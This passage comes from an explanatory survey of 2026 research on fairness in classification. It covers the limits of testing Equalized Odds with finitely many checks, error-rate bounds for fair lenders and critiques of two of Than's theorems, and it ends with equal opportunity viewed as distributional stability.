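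They also prove that, for any finite list of tests, some groups pass every test even though they differ. With m tests, they choose m + 2 separate ranges of feature values and adjust one group's share in each. Keeping all m test results and the total share unchanged gives m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknowns, and such equations always have a solution in which some adjustment is not zero. They then scale the adjustments down enough to keep every share positive.

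The theorem uses a very demanding notion of fairness. Under it, the data are fair only if the two groups have the same distribution of features, in which case any rule that ignores group membership treats the groups alike on average. For Equalized Odds, the positives in both groups must have the same distribution of features, and so must the negatives. Any difference is a violation, even one that no lender would ever use. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also leave out causal notions of fairness and those that compare individuals.

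An auditor can still confirm that a particular yes-or-no classifier meets Equalized Odds, despite the theorem. With two groups, this requires checking two equations. If a feature has only four values, as in the table, three well-chosen tests for each label show whether the groups match completely. If a score has infinitely many values, no finite number of cutoffs is enough, because error rates could be equal at all of them and still differ at another.

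A few good tests may also detect most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola rank possible tests by how much the data vary in each direction. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the best two tests was too small to measure. In the worst case, the undetected difference shrinks as the number of tests grows but never reaches zero.

### Other results from 2026

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if two groups have the same average loss, the overall loss cannot be lower than the lowest loss attainable in the group that is harder to predict. In the opening example, every rule has an error rate of at least 24% in group 0, so a lender with equal error rates in both groups has an overall error rate of at least 24%. Equalized Odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates, not equal overall error. The best classifier that meets it in this example is right for 76% of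 group 0 and 73% of group 1, because the groups' base rates differ.

Than also presents Equalized Odds as a special case, but the formula counts wrongly refused repayers as a share of the whole group instead of its repayers. In the opening example, these shares are 12% and 6%, although the true-positive rates are equal. The theorem also assumes that even the best rule makes some errors. When only wrong refusals count as errors, approving everyone produces none, so the theorem does not apply.

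Another of Than's theorems concerns learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. The proof shows that, for some populations, the ratio of the groups' errors averages at least one quarter, where the denominator has a minimum value to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Than concludes that no learning method can reliably avoid unequal performance. But a ratio of 1 means equal errors, so the bound does not rule out equality, and a method that always tosses a fair coin has equal errors in every population.

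Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, describe equal opportunity as a form of stability. If group 1 makes up a share s of all positives, the overall true-positive rate is

t₀ + s(t₁ − t₀).

This stays the same for every s exactly when t₀ = t₁. The same calculation for negatives gives the same result for the false-positive rate. A lender that meets Equalized Odds can therefore move to a city with a different mix of groups and keep the same overall error rates. For this to be guaranteed, each group's repayers must have the same distribution of features in both cities, and so must its defaulters. If steady incomes are rarer among group 0's repayers in the new city, the lender's error rates can differ between groups there even if its rule stays the same.
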